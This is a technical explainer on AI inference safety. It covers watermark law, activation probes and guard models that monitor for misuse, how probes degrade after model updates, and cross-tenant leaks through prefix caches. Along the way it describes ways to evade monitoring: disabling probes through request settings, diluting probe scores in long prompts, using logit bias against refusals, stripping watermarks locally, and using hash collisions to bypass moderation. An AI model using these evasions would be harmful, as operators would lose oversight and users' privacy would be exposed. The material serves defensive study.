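The sudden interest in watermarks is mainly due to a legal requirement. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to ensure that outputs are "marked in a machine-readable format" and detectable as artificial (quoted in Edwards, 2026, *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*).

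The Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. It kept the compliance date of 2 August 2026 for systems placed on the market from that day on, but extended the deadline for older systems to 2 December 2026 (Lewis Silkin, 2026). Both groups must now comply. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation.

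The European Commission has also published a code of practice on how to comply, which Addleshaw Goddard (2026) describes as voluntary. Anthropic signed the code in July, along with about 190 others. Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark to one region.

The duty fits a company that serves its own model much better than it fits open weights, because a watermark in the sampler isn't part of the weights and doesn't come with a download. vLLM supplies the code for a watermark, but each operator has to run it and manage the key.

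### Why providers hide the scores

An API can return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities of the chosen token and the most likely alternatives. By default, vLLM takes them from the model's raw output, before any mask or temperature is applied. A caller could therefore see a log-probability of −1.61 (20 per cent) for "wet" even when a mask blocks that word. The operator can switch to the processed values, which are the ones the sampler uses.

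Log-probabilities have legitimate uses, such as measuring how uncertain a model is about an answer. But customers of commercial APIs typically can't see the full next-token distribution, as Bahri and Wieting (2026) note in *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models*. They designed their watermark to need only the ability to sample text, so a company could mark the output of a model that someone else runs.

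One reason for the restriction is a 2024 finding that log-probabilities and logit bias, used together, could reveal some of the parameters of commercial models. A model's last layer multiplies its final activations by a fixed table of weights to produce the logits, so the logits of many answers contain information about that table. Providers responded by limiting what these features return and how callers can combine them. The table is a small part of the model, roughly 2 per cent of the weights in one of OPT-13B's size with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, but the finding showed that an API could leak parts of a model that its developer meant to keep secret.

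Another reason for providers to withhold token probabilities is that they help others copy a model through distillation. Someone training a copy learns more from the word "overcast" if they can also see that "grey" had a probability of 40 per cent and "windy" 10 per cent. Providers also worry about how logit bias affects behaviour, since a caller who can lower the scores of chosen words may be able to make refusals less likely.

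Sampling restrictions do not hold on a local runtime, where the user controls the sampler and can remove any ban or watermark. With llama.cpp, the user can change the temperature, reorder or drop sampling steps, bias or ban any token, impose a grammar, and read the probabilities of any number of candidate tokens.

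## Monitoring the model's internal states

A model's activations carry information about the whole text so far, while its logits only rank the candidates for a single position. A very small classifier can often detect from the activations that a request is harmful or that an answer is becoming harmful. The methods that make an engine fast also make its activations hard to access, even though the engine computes them anyway and reading them should in principle add almost no work.

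### What a linear probe computes

The simplest classifier of this kind is the linear probe. It takes the activations h_t that one layer produces for token t, a list of d numbers, and calculates

s_t = σ(w · h_t + b), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

Here w is a list of d weights and b is a single number. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the products and b, and uses σ to turn the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose a layer had only three activations per token, and for the latest token they were 2, −1 and 0.5. If the weights were 0.8, −0.5 and 1, and b were −1, the sum would be 1.6 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.6, and the score would be 0.83. An operator who had set the threshold at 0.8 would get an alarm.

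To train a probe, a developer runs harmful and harmless examples through the model, saves the activations and fits w and b so that the scores match the labels. The model's own weights do not change.

A probe uses the main model's activations, whereas a guard model has to process the text with its own weights. OPT-13B produces 5,120 activations per token in each layer, so a linear probe for it has 5,121 parameters and takes up about 10 KB. The probe needs roughly 10,000 operations per token, compared with 26 billion for the model itself. However, a probe can detect only what the main model represents. If the main model doesn't represent a chemical as dangerous, a probe on its activations probably won't detect the danger either.

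Probes may help detect misuse when a user tells the model to replace chemical names with harmless words. The model has to keep track of the real chemicals to use the substitutes consistently, so its activations may reveal them even when the text doesn't.

Probes also add little delay. A token's score is ready one pass after the engine picks that token, so an API server that holds back a single token can check each one before the user sees it. At Ana's 50 tokens a second, this delays the text by 0.02 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for the guard model that checked 20 tokens at a time.

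### Why fast engines get in the way

Researchers usually read activations with a hook, a Python function that runs whenever a chosen layer finishes. Hooks require eager execution because Python code doesn't run while a CUDA graph is replayed.

An operator can switch off CUDA graphs, but this slows generation for every user. Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) used each of two popular research tools that depend on eager execution, NNsight and TransformerLens, to alter the activations of one layer in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The time between tokens rose by 154 per cent with NNsight and 443 per cent with TransformerLens. Their own system, OrigaMI, builds the same operation into vLLM's CUDA graph and added 1.2 per cent.

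Batching is the other obstacle. vLLM puts the activations for all requests in one table, with a row for each token. If Ana's 200-token prompt goes through prefill while 47 other users are decoding, the table has 247 rows, of which 200 are hers. A probe can score all the rows at once, but the engine has to keep track of which request each score belongs to. If it mixed them up, it might cut off Ana's answer and let another user's harmful one through.

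OrigaMI keeps a grid in GPU memory with one bit for every pairing of a request and a probe. The runtime fills in the grid before each pass, and the recorded operations read it to find the rows they should act on, so the recording can stay the same while the batch changes. However, OrigaMI lets a request exclude a probe through its own settings. On a public server, the gateway would have to strip those settings to prevent users from switching off the monitoring.

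Some detectors use attention scores, which show how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. Current engines never store these scores, because the standard attention code computes them in small pieces and discards them. Blum and colleagues modified that code to export only scores above a threshold, which reduced throughput by 5.2 per cent in a test with prompts of about 16,000 tokens. Computing the scores a second time reduced throughput by 19.9 per cent.

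### vLLM Hook

IBM researchers built a plug-in for vLLM that first used ordinary hooks and later moved away from them. *vLLM Hook v0* (Ko and Chen, 2026) described the first version in March. The operator lists the layers to monitor in a configuration file, and the plug-in attaches PyTorch hooks to them once the model has loaded. The hooks save the chosen values, and a separate program analyses them afterwards.

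One of their examples detects prompt injection, in which a document or web page contains instructions meant to hijack the model that reads it. The analysis measures how much attention certain parts of the model pay to the operator's original instruction. A low value suggests that the model is following other text instead. In this design, the analysis runs after the model has finished, so it can flag an answer but can't stop one halfway.

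The first version of the plug-in was slow. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, used it to extract every layer's activations from a server that received one request a second. The first token took 10 to 15 times as long as without the plug-in, and later tokens took 5 to 8 times as long. Each hook made the model wait while it copied data from the GPU to main memory, and the hooks also prevented the use of CUDA graphs. Yu, Xiong and colleagues had built a rival tool, and a typical probe needs only one to three layers, so these figures overstate how much a probe would have slowed the server. But even a small fraction of that slowdown would be unwelcome on a busy server.

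The DMI-Lib tool places an operation inside the model that copies the activations to a reserved area of GPU memory. Because this is an ordinary GPU operation at a fixed address, the engine can record it with the rest of the graph. A separate process on the CPU then collects the data while the model keeps running. Extracting every layer's activations added less than 10 per cent to the time per token at up to 16 requests a second.

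Version 1 of vLLM Hook works on the same principle. It captures activations inside the CUDA graphs by default and uses hooks only in eager mode. The effect on decoding is small according to its documentation, which gives no figure.

Even with capture inside the graph, moving activations off the GPU can exceed the connection's bandwidth. DMI-Lib then lets the operator choose whether to make the model wait or skip capturing some requests. A safety monitor that skipped requests would miss them when the server is busiest. Running the probe on the GPU and exporting only the scores is usually better. For a prompt of 8,000 tokens, the activations of four layers in an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model take up 268 MB, while one two-byte score per token takes up 16 KB.

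### vLLM's own hidden-state extraction

vLLM gained a built-in way to export activations, which it calls hidden states, on 2 March 2026, when the project merged code by Schmitt-Ulms (2026). The purpose had little to do with safety. Some draft models for speculative decoding take the main model's activations as input, so training them requires a large supply. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* lists the uses as training such draft models, distillation and offline analysis.

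As Schmitt-Ulms explains in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, the design reuses vLLM's existing ability to pass activations to draft models and to export the KV cache. It adds a dummy draft model that stores the activations it receives in its own KV cache. An export component then writes that cache to disk, and the response to the request includes the file's location.

This arrangement works well with prefix caching. When a prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, the engine can reuse the stored activations along with the keys and values, so the exported file still covers the whole prompt. The activations from four layers of the Qwen model take about 33 KB of memory per token, which would add a third to a KV cache of 0.1 MB per token.

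The feature saves activations only for the prompt, which is a serious gap for live monitoring. Schmitt-Ulms recommends requesting a single output token and discarding it. The first version also made the engine wait while it wrote to disk. An operator could use it to check prompts, slowly, but not to monitor an answer as the model generates it.

vLLM's built-in activation extraction is more useful for training probes. Developers often collect activations with Hugging Face's Transformers library and then serve the model with vLLM, and small differences between the two can cause errors. Built-in extraction lets them train a probe on activations from the same software that will run it. IBM's *vLLM Hook* compared its plug-in with the built-in extraction and found that the plug-in is much faster when a probe needs only the last token of the prompt, and that it avoids the extra GPU memory use. That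 comparison predates version 1.

### Probes that record nothing

A probe inside a CUDA graph can fail unnoticed. *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory* (2026) gives an example involving instruments that measured how a model uses its attention memory. Running them at every step cut the throughput of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model by 52.8 per cent. The obvious remedy was to measure only one step in 64.

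However, the check for whether to measure was written in Python, which runs only while the engine records the graph. In the test, the recordings happened to leave the measurement out, so every replay did too, and the instruments collected no data during the entire workload. The overhead also fell to nothing, which an operator could easily have mistaken for success. A safety probe with the same fault would raise no alarms and add no overhead.

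*Language Model Security Modules* (2026) guards against this kind of failure. If the engine did not capture the activations for a request, the user gets a fixed refusal instead of an unchecked answer. The system also marks vLLM's stored graphs so that the engine can't reuse one that it compiled without the probe. The drawback is that a fault in the monitor now interrupts the service. That seems right for a filter against weapons instructions but excessive for one against rude jokes.

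The same system works with prefix caching because it reads the prompt's activations only at the last token, which vLLM always computes even if the rest comes from the cache. Attention lets that token draw on everything before it, so its activations can reflect the whole prompt. A probe that combines scores from every token can't use this approach.

### SingProbe

Most research probes work with one or two models. In August 2026, Ant Group's Sing Team published probes for 29 open-weight models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, with code to run them in SGLang and vLLM (*SingProbe Technical Report*). Operators of these models can therefore add a probe without training one themselves.

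SingProbe combines the activations of several layers and produces ten scores at every token. Eight classify the user's request, seven for categories of risk and one for safe requests. The ninth estimates whether the answer is unsafe, and the tenth whether it contains invented facts.

Most training data label only complete answers, and Qwen's method of finding the turning point takes a lot of computing. The Sing Team instead gives every token the label of the whole answer, but weights the tokens unequally:

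α_t = exp(β × p_t / T) / Σ_j exp(β × p_j / T),

where p_t is the probe's current estimate of the risk at token t, and T controls how much the weights differ. If T is 0.4 and β is 1, a token with an estimated risk of 0.9 counts about seven times as much as one with a risk of 0.1. In a harmful answer, the innocent opening therefore has little influence. In a safe answer, the tokens that count most are the ones the probe wrongly finds suspicious, which are the ones it needs to learn from.

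At the start of training, the estimates are close to random, and strong weights would amplify their errors. The Sing Team says Anthropic's method, which also gives more weight to suspicious tokens, has this weakness. SingProbe keeps β near zero while the estimates are alike, so that every token counts equally, and increases β as the estimates spread out.

The Sing Team reports that SingProbe adds less than 0.5 per cent overhead to serving. In an independent test on a different model, the added time per token was 1.2 to 1.7 per cent.

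### A verifier in the second row

That test comes from *Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026), which presents ToRA, a method meant to match a guard model's accuracy with overhead close to a probe's. ToRA uses the arithmetic units that sit idle when a model decodes for one user.

In a model with 28 layers, the lower 14 run as usual. In the upper 14, the engine processes two rows for the newest token instead of one. The first row belongs to the generator and produces the next word. The second belongs to a verifier, which starts from the same activations and passes through the same weights W with a small correction,

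y = W x + s × B(A x),

where A and B are small tables of trained numbers, as in a LoRA adapter, and s is a fixed scale. The GPU reads W from memory once and applies it to both rows. The verifier also reads the generator's KV cache, so it needs none of its own. A small classifier at the top turns the second row into the probability that the answer is harmful. The generator's row never uses anything from the verifier's, so the answer stays the same.

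Zibakhsh and colleagues compared ToRA with SingProbe and with Qwen3Guard-Stream, the guard model that labels every token. All three monitored Qwen3-0.6B as it served one user on a single NVIDIA A6000 GPU. The guard model and the generator each had 0.6 billion parameters. The F1 scores are averages over eight collections of answers and nine of prompts. The detection rates come from Qwen's test of 813 harmful answers, with each tool set to flag at most 5 or 1 per cent of the safe answers in a separate set.

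| | Qwen3Guard-Stream | SingProbe | ToRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on answers | 80.4 | 77.6 | 81.4 |
| F1 on prompts | 84.6 | 83.0 | 86.3 |
| Harmful answers caught, 5% setting | 84.7% | 71.8% | 83.6% |
| Harmful answers caught, 1% setting | 61.0% | 48.5% | 59.5% |
| Median delay after harm begins, 5% setting | 7 tokens | 7 tokens | 5 tokens |
| Added time per token | 85.9% | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| Tokens per second (336 without monitoring) | 181 | 331 | 325 |
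| Added memory at about 8,000 tokens | 2,049 MiB | 6.3 MiB | 9.3 MiB |

The differences in speed and memory are convincing for this setting because all three systems ran alongside the same generator code. The accuracy scores are harder to interpret because Zibakhsh and colleagues trained ToRA on the training portions of several of the test collections, but used the published versions of the other two systems, which were trained on different data. ToRA also learned from Qwen3Guard-Stream where harm begins, which probably helped it on Qwen's test.

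To separate the effect of ToRA's design from that of its training data, they trained an ordinary probe on the same examples, using the three layers that SingProbe reads. The probe reached an F1 of 72.5 on answers, against 81.5 for ToRA under the same conditions. On prompts, it reached 81.3, against 86.7 for ToRA. This is the best evidence that adapting the upper layers helps. But SingProbe gets 77.6 on answers from the same three layers, so better training would close part of the gap.

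SingProbe scored highest on the Sing Team's own benchmark, with an AUC of 98.6 per cent, compared with 94.5 for Qwen3Guard-Stream and 92.8 for ToRA. AUC is the chance that a tool gives a random harmful answer a higher score than a random safe one. The same language model labelled both the benchmark and SingProbe's training data, which favours SingProbe much as Qwen's test favours ToRA. On another set of safe answers, at the 5 per cent setting, SingProbe raised false alarms on 4.8 per cent and the other two tools on more than 8 per cent.

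The 85.9 per cent for the guard model also depends on its size relative to the generator. When a GPU decodes for one user, the time per token is roughly proportional to the weights it has to read. Beside a generator with 8 billion parameters, the same guard model, with 0.6 billion, would add about 7.5 per cent. ToRA's advantage over a small guard model therefore shrinks as the generator grows, unless memory is very tight. Zibakhsh and colleagues tested ToRA's speed only in complete models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, and its accuracy only at 0.6 billion.

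ToRA suits a personal device much better than a busy server. The second row increases the arithmetic by an estimated 41 per cent at a context of about 4,000 tokens. With one user, this adds almost no delay, but once a large batch keeps the arithmetic units busy, throughput could fall by as much as 29 per cent (1 − 1/1.41). A linear probe avoids this problem because it needs only 10,000 operations per token.

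### Many probes on a busy server

Most of the evidence that probes slow serving only slightly under load comes from OrigaMI and a second system from the same university. Blum and colleagues saturated vLLM with requests and ran nine monitoring and steering methods, one at a time, on models with up to 123 billion parameters. The methods reduced throughput by 1.84 per cent on average. Running six together on the eight-billion-parameter Llama model reduced it by 9.7 per cent.

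An operator may want far more than six probes, with separate ones for bioweapons, malware, fraud, leaks of personal data and so on. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) made probes small enough to run by the thousand. A network called a sparse autoencoder first converts the activations into a much longer list of features, of which only a few are active at any token. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as "an offer" or "a personal address".

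A GateWatch probe is a short logical rule over a few features. One example rule flags "Get your free prize" as spam because the message activates the offer feature and does not end with a personal address. The rule allows "Thanks, John" because it ends with a name. The average rule uses 3.8 features and 3.5 logical operations, and the engine computes only the features that some rule needs. A person can also read the rule and see why it raised an alarm, which is impossible with a probe made of 5,120 weights.

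With 1,000 of these probes monitoring Gemma-2-9B in vLLM on one A100, throughput stayed at 97 to 98 per cent of the original, and nearly all the KV cache space remained available. With 1,000 larger probes, either small neural networks or classifiers over full autoencoders, covering all layers and tokens, throughput fell to between 66 and 81 per cent. Many of the 1,000 rules were artificial, so this test measured only the effect on speed and memory. Plain linear probes using the same streaming method kept 95 to 96 per cent of the throughput, so an operator who doesn't need readable rules gains little speed from GateWatch.

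GateWatch averaged 80.5 per cent accuracy over 24 general tasks, such as spotting spam and clickbait. The best ordinary probe reached 83.8 per cent, although it read only one layer at one token while GateWatch could use every layer and token. GateWatch's accuracy fell to 74 per cent when it was given the same restricted access. It did worst on tasks that depended on how two sentences relate, which matters for safety because a harmful request often combines harmless parts.

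Using many probes also produces more false alarms. If each of 1,000 probes wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless requests, and their errors were independent, together they would flag 1 − 0.9999^1000, or 9.5 per cent, of harmless requests. An operator could hardly block every request that any one probe flagged.

### Probes in Gemini and Claude

Google uses probes to detect misuse in publicly available versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (Kramár et al., 2026) describes this work and reports that a probe trained on one kind of input can fail on another, especially when it is trained on short prompts and used on long ones.

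Averaging a probe's scores over a whole prompt can hide a short harmful passage. Suppose a user hides a 100-token request for malware in a 20,000-token prompt. If the probe scores those 100 tokens at 0.9 and the rest at 0.02, the average is 0.024, hardly more than the 0.02 of a harmless prompt. Taking the highest score instead gives 0.9, but then one odd token can trigger a false alarm. A compromise is to average over short stretches and take the highest of those averages.

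Kramár and colleagues got the best balance between accuracy and computation by pairing a probe with a language model that checks its classifications. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ is a similar cascade, in which a lightweight classifier reads Claude's activations and selects what a more computationally intensive stage examines. Cunningham and colleagues reported that the system needed about a fortieth of the computation of the single large classifier they compared it with.

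In a cascade, a mistaken refusal requires errors at both stages. If the first stage flags 5 per cent of harmless exchanges and the second wrongly confirms 1 per cent of those, the cascade refuses 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05 per cent, of harmless exchanges. But harm gets through if either stage misses it. If each stage catches 95 per cent of the harmful exchanges it receives, the cascade catches only about 90 per cent, so the first stage needs a low threshold for flagging.

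Anthropic's actual refusal rate was also 0.05 per cent of conversations, and some of those refusals were justified. These are strong results from real traffic, and they can't be attributed to small models or single-user tests. But outsiders can't run Anthropic's probes, so the Sing Team had to reproduce the method to compare it with SingProbe.

### When the model changes

The main objection to probes is that they can become inaccurate. A probe depends on how one particular model arranges its activations, and further training can rearrange them. An outdated probe still produces a score between 0 and 1, so the operator gets no error message.

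*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, June 2026) tests how often this happens. The benchmark covers two open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and linear probes for four targets: harmful requests, personal data, high-stakes situations, and the difference between dangerous requests and safe ones that resemble them. Duan trained each probe on the original model, froze it, and measured its AUC again after one of twelve updates to the model. Repeating this with different layers and training samples gave 2,520 comparisons.

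Quantization did little damage to the probes. Across the three groups of quantization methods, 0.8 to 3.3 per cent of the probes lost at least 0.05 of AUC, and none fell below 0.70, Duan's threshold for an unusable probe. Fine-tuning with LoRA adapters did much more damage, with 43 per cent of the probes losing at least 0.05 and nearly 14 per cent becoming unusable. The results were almost the same whether the runtime kept the adapter separate or merged it into the weights. Fine-tuning on top of a quantized model caused large losses in 54 per cent of cases.

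Losses also varied with what the probes were meant to detect. Across all updates, 57 per cent of the probes for personal data lost at least 0.05, compared with 36 per cent for harmful requests and 8 per cent for telling dangerous requests from safe lookalikes. Two of the seven fine-tuning runs taught the model to remove personal data, which directly altered what the personal-data probes were meant to detect.

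The information a probe uses usually survives the update. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they typically recovered 98 per cent of the lost performance. A simplified calculation shows how the old probe can still fail. If harmful and harmless prompts lie three standard deviations apart along the probe's direction, its AUC is about 0.98. If fine-tuning rotates that difference by 60 degrees, only half of it still lies along the old direction, and the AUC drops to about 0.86. A new probe pointing in the new direction would have an AUC of about 0.98 again.

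This also suggests an easy way to repair the old probe. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and updated models, then fits a matrix A that maps the new activations to the old ones as closely as possible. The old probe is then applied to A h_t instead of h_t. Because w · (A h_t) equals (Aᵀ w) · h_t, the operator can compute the new weights Aᵀ w once, and the repaired probe runs as fast as before.

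Duan tried this on 216 combinations of model, probe and update. The method repaired all 111 that needed it, without new labels. The standard was lenient, since a probe passed if it regained half of what it had lost or rose above 0.70. But the probes for personal data did far better, with AUCs of 0.853 to 0.861 after repair, compared with 0.855 before the update.

An operator with hundreds of probes could also predict which ones need checking first. Duan trained a model to rank probes by their expected loss, using only information available before the updated model is tested. Rechecking the 30 per cent of probes ranked highest found up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than choosing probes by simpler methods. The ranking worked less well for a model that was not in the training data, and Duan recommends using it to prioritise tests, not replace them.

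These findings are reassuring for a provider like Anthropic or Google, which knows when it updates a model and can repair or retrain its probes before release. They are less reassuring for a server that offers many LoRA adapters on top of one model, because each adapter may shift the activations differently and require a separate repair to the probes. If a customer can load an adapter without the operator's knowledge, nobody will make that repair.

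An operator who switches to a different model has to train new probes or find published ones. Duan did not test switching models.

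## Separation between users of a shared server

Isolation on a shared server means that one tenant (a user or customer) can neither learn what another has sent nor change what another gets back. Filters and probes have a different purpose, which is to stop a user from getting something harmful out of the model. Without isolation, one user may find out something about another even if neither asks the model for anything harmful.

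Authenticating users does not isolate them from each other. Suppose a hosting company runs a single vLLM server for 100 organisations. Its gateway checks every key and identifies each user, but their requests then share batches and caches, and vLLM does not isolate tenants who use the same server process.

### What a fast first token gives away

The first token arrives sooner when the beginning of a prompt is already in the prefix cache, and anyone who sends a request can time the difference. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, ran a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model in vLLM on an A100 and found that the first token took 22 per cent as long with a cached prompt as with a new one.

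Suppose the university's counselling service uses the model to summarise notes, which always begin with a standard form and the student's name. Someone at another organisation who knows the form could send it with Ana's name filled in. A quick reply would suggest that the service had recently summarised notes about Ana, even though the reply would contain nothing from those notes and the cached keys and values would never leave the server.

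The public catalogue of software flaws lists this leak in vLLM as CVE-2025-46570. OSV's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025) rates its severity as low, at 2.6 out of 10, because an attacker needs an account, success is difficult and only limited information leaks. That rating seems fair for most servers, but not for one that handles counselling notes, where confirming a single name does harm.

In *Leaking Secrets from Prefix Caches*, which vLLM's documentation cites, response times distinguished cached from new prompts with an AUC of 0.99 when the first eight tokens matched. The original advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-4qjh-9fv9-r85r*, reports the same figure from tests with a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. With only one matching token, the AUC was 0.571, little better than guessing.

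The experiment used a vLLM block size of 2 tokens, however, while the default is 16. Because vLLM reuses only full blocks, a match of eight tokens has no effect at the default setting, and an attacker must guess 16 tokens correctly to see any difference. This is very hard with free text but much easier with a standard form in which only the name is unknown.

vLLM's remedy for the leak is an option that the operator or client has to use. Without it, even the current version lets all callers share cached prefixes, although OSV's entry lists only versions before 0.9.0 as affected.

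### Caches in commercial services

A provider may share cached prompts only among one user's requests, among all users in an organisation, or among all its users. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu et al., 2025) tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. It compared response times for prompts that should have been cached with times for new prompts, and used different accounts to see how widely each provider shared its cache.

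Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers. Seven of those shared the cache globally, so any customer's prompt could speed up the response to any other customer's. Timings measured over the internet identified cached prompts with an average precision of about 0.8, but the researchers did not find it practical to extract whole prompts. At least five providers made changes after learning of the results.

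A follow-up a year later suggests that such changes work as long as each customer deals directly with the provider. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested one model each at OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks between 12 November and 8 December 2025. One account sent a prompt of 4,096 random tokens, then another sent a prompt that began with the first 3,891 of them. In 250 trials per provider, Fahey detected no cache sharing between accounts.

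Cache sharing between accounts reappeared when the requests went through OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many providers through one API. By default, OpenRouter uses its own credentials with each provider, so all its customers look like one organisation to the provider. At Fireworks, the first token arrived after an average of 0.386 seconds when the beginning of the prompt was cached and 0.428 seconds when it was not. At OpenAI, 4.8 per cent of the requests from the second account used the first account's cache. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own provider keys to OpenRouter.

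At Groq, a field in the reply that gives the number of tokens taken from the cache showed that OpenRouter customers were sharing cached prompts throughout the test. Response times alone were inconclusive. Customers want the cached-token count because providers charge less for cached tokens, but when it is reported, hiding the difference in speed is not always enough to conceal cache hits. The university would have the same problem if its gateway sent all students' requests to a commercial provider under a single key.

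### Salting the cache

vLLM's remedy is the cache salt, a string that accompanies a request. vLLM mixes the salt into the hash of the first block, along with the block's tokens and other values such as the identity of any LoRA adapter. This changes all the later hashes too, so two requests with the same text but different salts can't reuse each other's blocks. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts models, compares the salt to an invisible first word. The model itself never receives it.

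The salt has to be secret. If Ana's salt were her user name, Ben could put it in his own request and use her part of the cache, which would bring the timing leak back. vLLM recommends random 256-bit values. Some services leave the choice to customers, and W&B's *Prefix caching* explains how to set a salt on its hosted models. But a customer who forgets to set one gets no protection, so it is safer for the gateway to add the salt and overwrite whatever the client sent. Addagada's design calculates each salt from the caller's identity and a secret key held by the operator, so the gateway doesn't need to store the salts.

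vLLM warns that salts "are not an isolation boundary". A salt changes which cached prefixes a request can reuse, and nothing else. Ana and Ben still share the scheduler, the GPU's memory and other caches, and an error in the engine's bookkeeping could still mix up their data. Ben can also notice that the server has become slow and conclude that other tenants are busy. For tenants who need real isolation, vLLM recommends a dedicated instance each, meaning a separate copy of the runtime with its own model weights and cache.

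### What separate caches cost

Suppose the hosting company offers the same assistant to all 100 organisations, and 20 people in each organisation use it. Every prompt starts with the same 2,000 tokens of instructions. If the model needs 0.82 MB of cache per token, as OPT-13B does, one copy of the instructions takes 1.6 GB. The table shows how much memory the company would need to keep every copy in the cache.

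| Arrangement | Who could detect Ana's prompts by timing | Copies of the instructions | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No salt | Any customer | 1 | 1.6 GB |
| One salt per organisation | Other people at the university | 100 | 164 GB |
| One salt per user | Nobody else | 2,000 | 3.3 TB |
| One instance per organisation | Other people at the university | 100 | 164 GB, plus 2.6 TB for weights |

No operator would keep 2,000 copies, because the A100 in the earlier example has 12 GB for its cache, enough for seven. The engine would instead keep discarding copies and recomputing them. Each recomputation would take 52 trillion operations (2,000 tokens at 26 billion each) and make the user wait at least 0.17 seconds. Grouped-query attention would reduce the memory needed for each copy to about an eighth but leave most of the computation.

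If each organisation writes its own instructions, a salt per organisation barely reduces cache reuse, because the organisations had little to share. This is a sensible default for most hosts. A hospital might also want a salt for each user, since its staff should not be able to find out which patients their colleagues are asking about. Dedicated instances are the most expensive choice, because each one needs its own copy of the weights and has fewer requests to batch.

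*Cache Salting for Secure and Flexible Prefix Caching in vLLM*, the April 2025 proposal for salts by vLLM contributor dr75, included a way to avoid most of this duplication by setting salts per message. The common instructions would have no salt, a document might have the university's, and Ana's question would have hers. All 2,000 users could then share one copy of the instructions without exposing their questions. This is harder to build because the engine has to track where each message begins after the chat template combines them into a single sequence. dr75 therefore suggested starting with one salt per request, which is what vLLM's documentation describes today.

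Addagada estimates that adding the salt only where prompts begin to differ preserves 93 per cent of the benefit of prefix caching. That figure comes from a simulation calibrated with measurements from real hardware. The method assumes that the shared part of the prompts contains nothing private, so a customer's instructions need a salt too if they are a trade secret.

Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, object to separate caches altogether. In their tests with a 14-billion-parameter model under moderate load, isolating the caches increased ordinary users' median wait for the first token by about 45 per cent. Their system, Mirage, lets everyone share the cache and hides the speed difference when someone appears to be probing it.

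Mirage relies on an attacker learning very little from each response time. To learn which of 1,000 students a note is about, an attacker would need about 500 guesses on average, all with the same beginning and different names. Mirage counts how many new continuations follow each sensitive beginning. Once the count passes a limit, the gateway delays answers so that the first token arrives about when it would without the cache, and delays the rest of the stream by the same amount. The GPU still reuses the cached values and can work on other requests during the delay. Because Mirage counts per beginning, not per account, an attacker gains little by opening more accounts.

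In tests with three families of models, Mirage reduced the success of three published attacks to nearly the level of random guessing. But it does not delay the first few guesses. Someone who only wants to know whether Ana sees a counsellor needs a single guess, so Mirage would not hide the answer, although a salt would. Mirage is therefore better suited to protecting long secrets that an attacker has to piece together, such as a company's instructions.

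### When the engine reuses the wrong entry

Poor isolation can also corrupt answers. vLLM finds cached blocks by their hashes, so if two different blocks have the same hash, the engine may use keys and values from the wrong text. vLLM originally used Python's built-in hash function, which produces 64-bit numbers. Accidental collisions are very unlikely at that length. Among a million cached blocks, the chance that any two collide is about

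n² / (2 × 2^64) = 10^12 / (3.7 × 10^19),

or 1 in 37 million.

A change in Python 3.12 made one of the values in vLLM's hash calculation predictable, according to Corgea's *vLLM uses Python 3.12 built-in hash() which leads to predictable hash collisions*. Someone who knew which prompts were in use might therefore be able to construct a different prompt with the same hash, causing the model to answer another user as if that user's prompt had begun with different text. This flaw is CVE-2025-25183.

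A collision can also defeat a text filter, because the gateway checks the words that Ana sent while the model works from cached values computed from other words. *Cache Me, Catch You* showed that collisions can deliver malicious content to users and bypass content moderation. The researchers informed six projects, including vLLM and SGLang. All six acknowledged the problems, and vLLM, GPTCache and AIBrix adopted the proposed fixes.

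Since version 0.11, vLLM has defaulted to SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function for which nobody knows how to construct collisions. The extra computation is trivial. In *Avoiding hash collisions in prefix cache*, a discussion on vLLM's forum, a developer measured that hashing 50,000 tokens took 0.34 milliseconds with the built-in function and 2 to 3.6 milliseconds with SHA-256. Prefill for that many tokens would take a 13-billion-parameter model more than four seconds on the A100. vLLM still offers a faster, non-cryptographic function, with a warning that collisions could leak private information between tenants.

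Images and other media can cause a similar mix-up without any hash collision. A client may attach its own identifier to an image, and vLLM uses that identifier to look up the image in its caches, which avoids hashing a large file. If Ana's and Ben's programs both call their first image "image1", vLLM treats them as the same image. If Ana's photograph arrives first, Ben gets an answer about her photograph when he asks about his chart. Ben could also reuse her identifier on purpose to learn what the photograph shows.

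A salt doesn't fully solve this problem, because vLLM uses the identifiers in three caches and the salt protects only the prefix cache. Clients can avoid accidental collisions by choosing long random identifiers. The gateway can provide stronger protection by making each identifier specific to its tenant, or by removing the identifiers so that vLLM hashes the files instead.

### What an eavesdropper can learn

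Even a dedicated instance leaks some information to anyone who can watch the network, such as an internet provider or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi. Chat services encrypt their traffic with TLS, the standard for secure websites. TLS hides the content of each message but not its size, because the encrypted version is longer than the original by a fixed amount. If the API server streams one token at a time, the observer can see how much longer one token is than another and when each one arrives.

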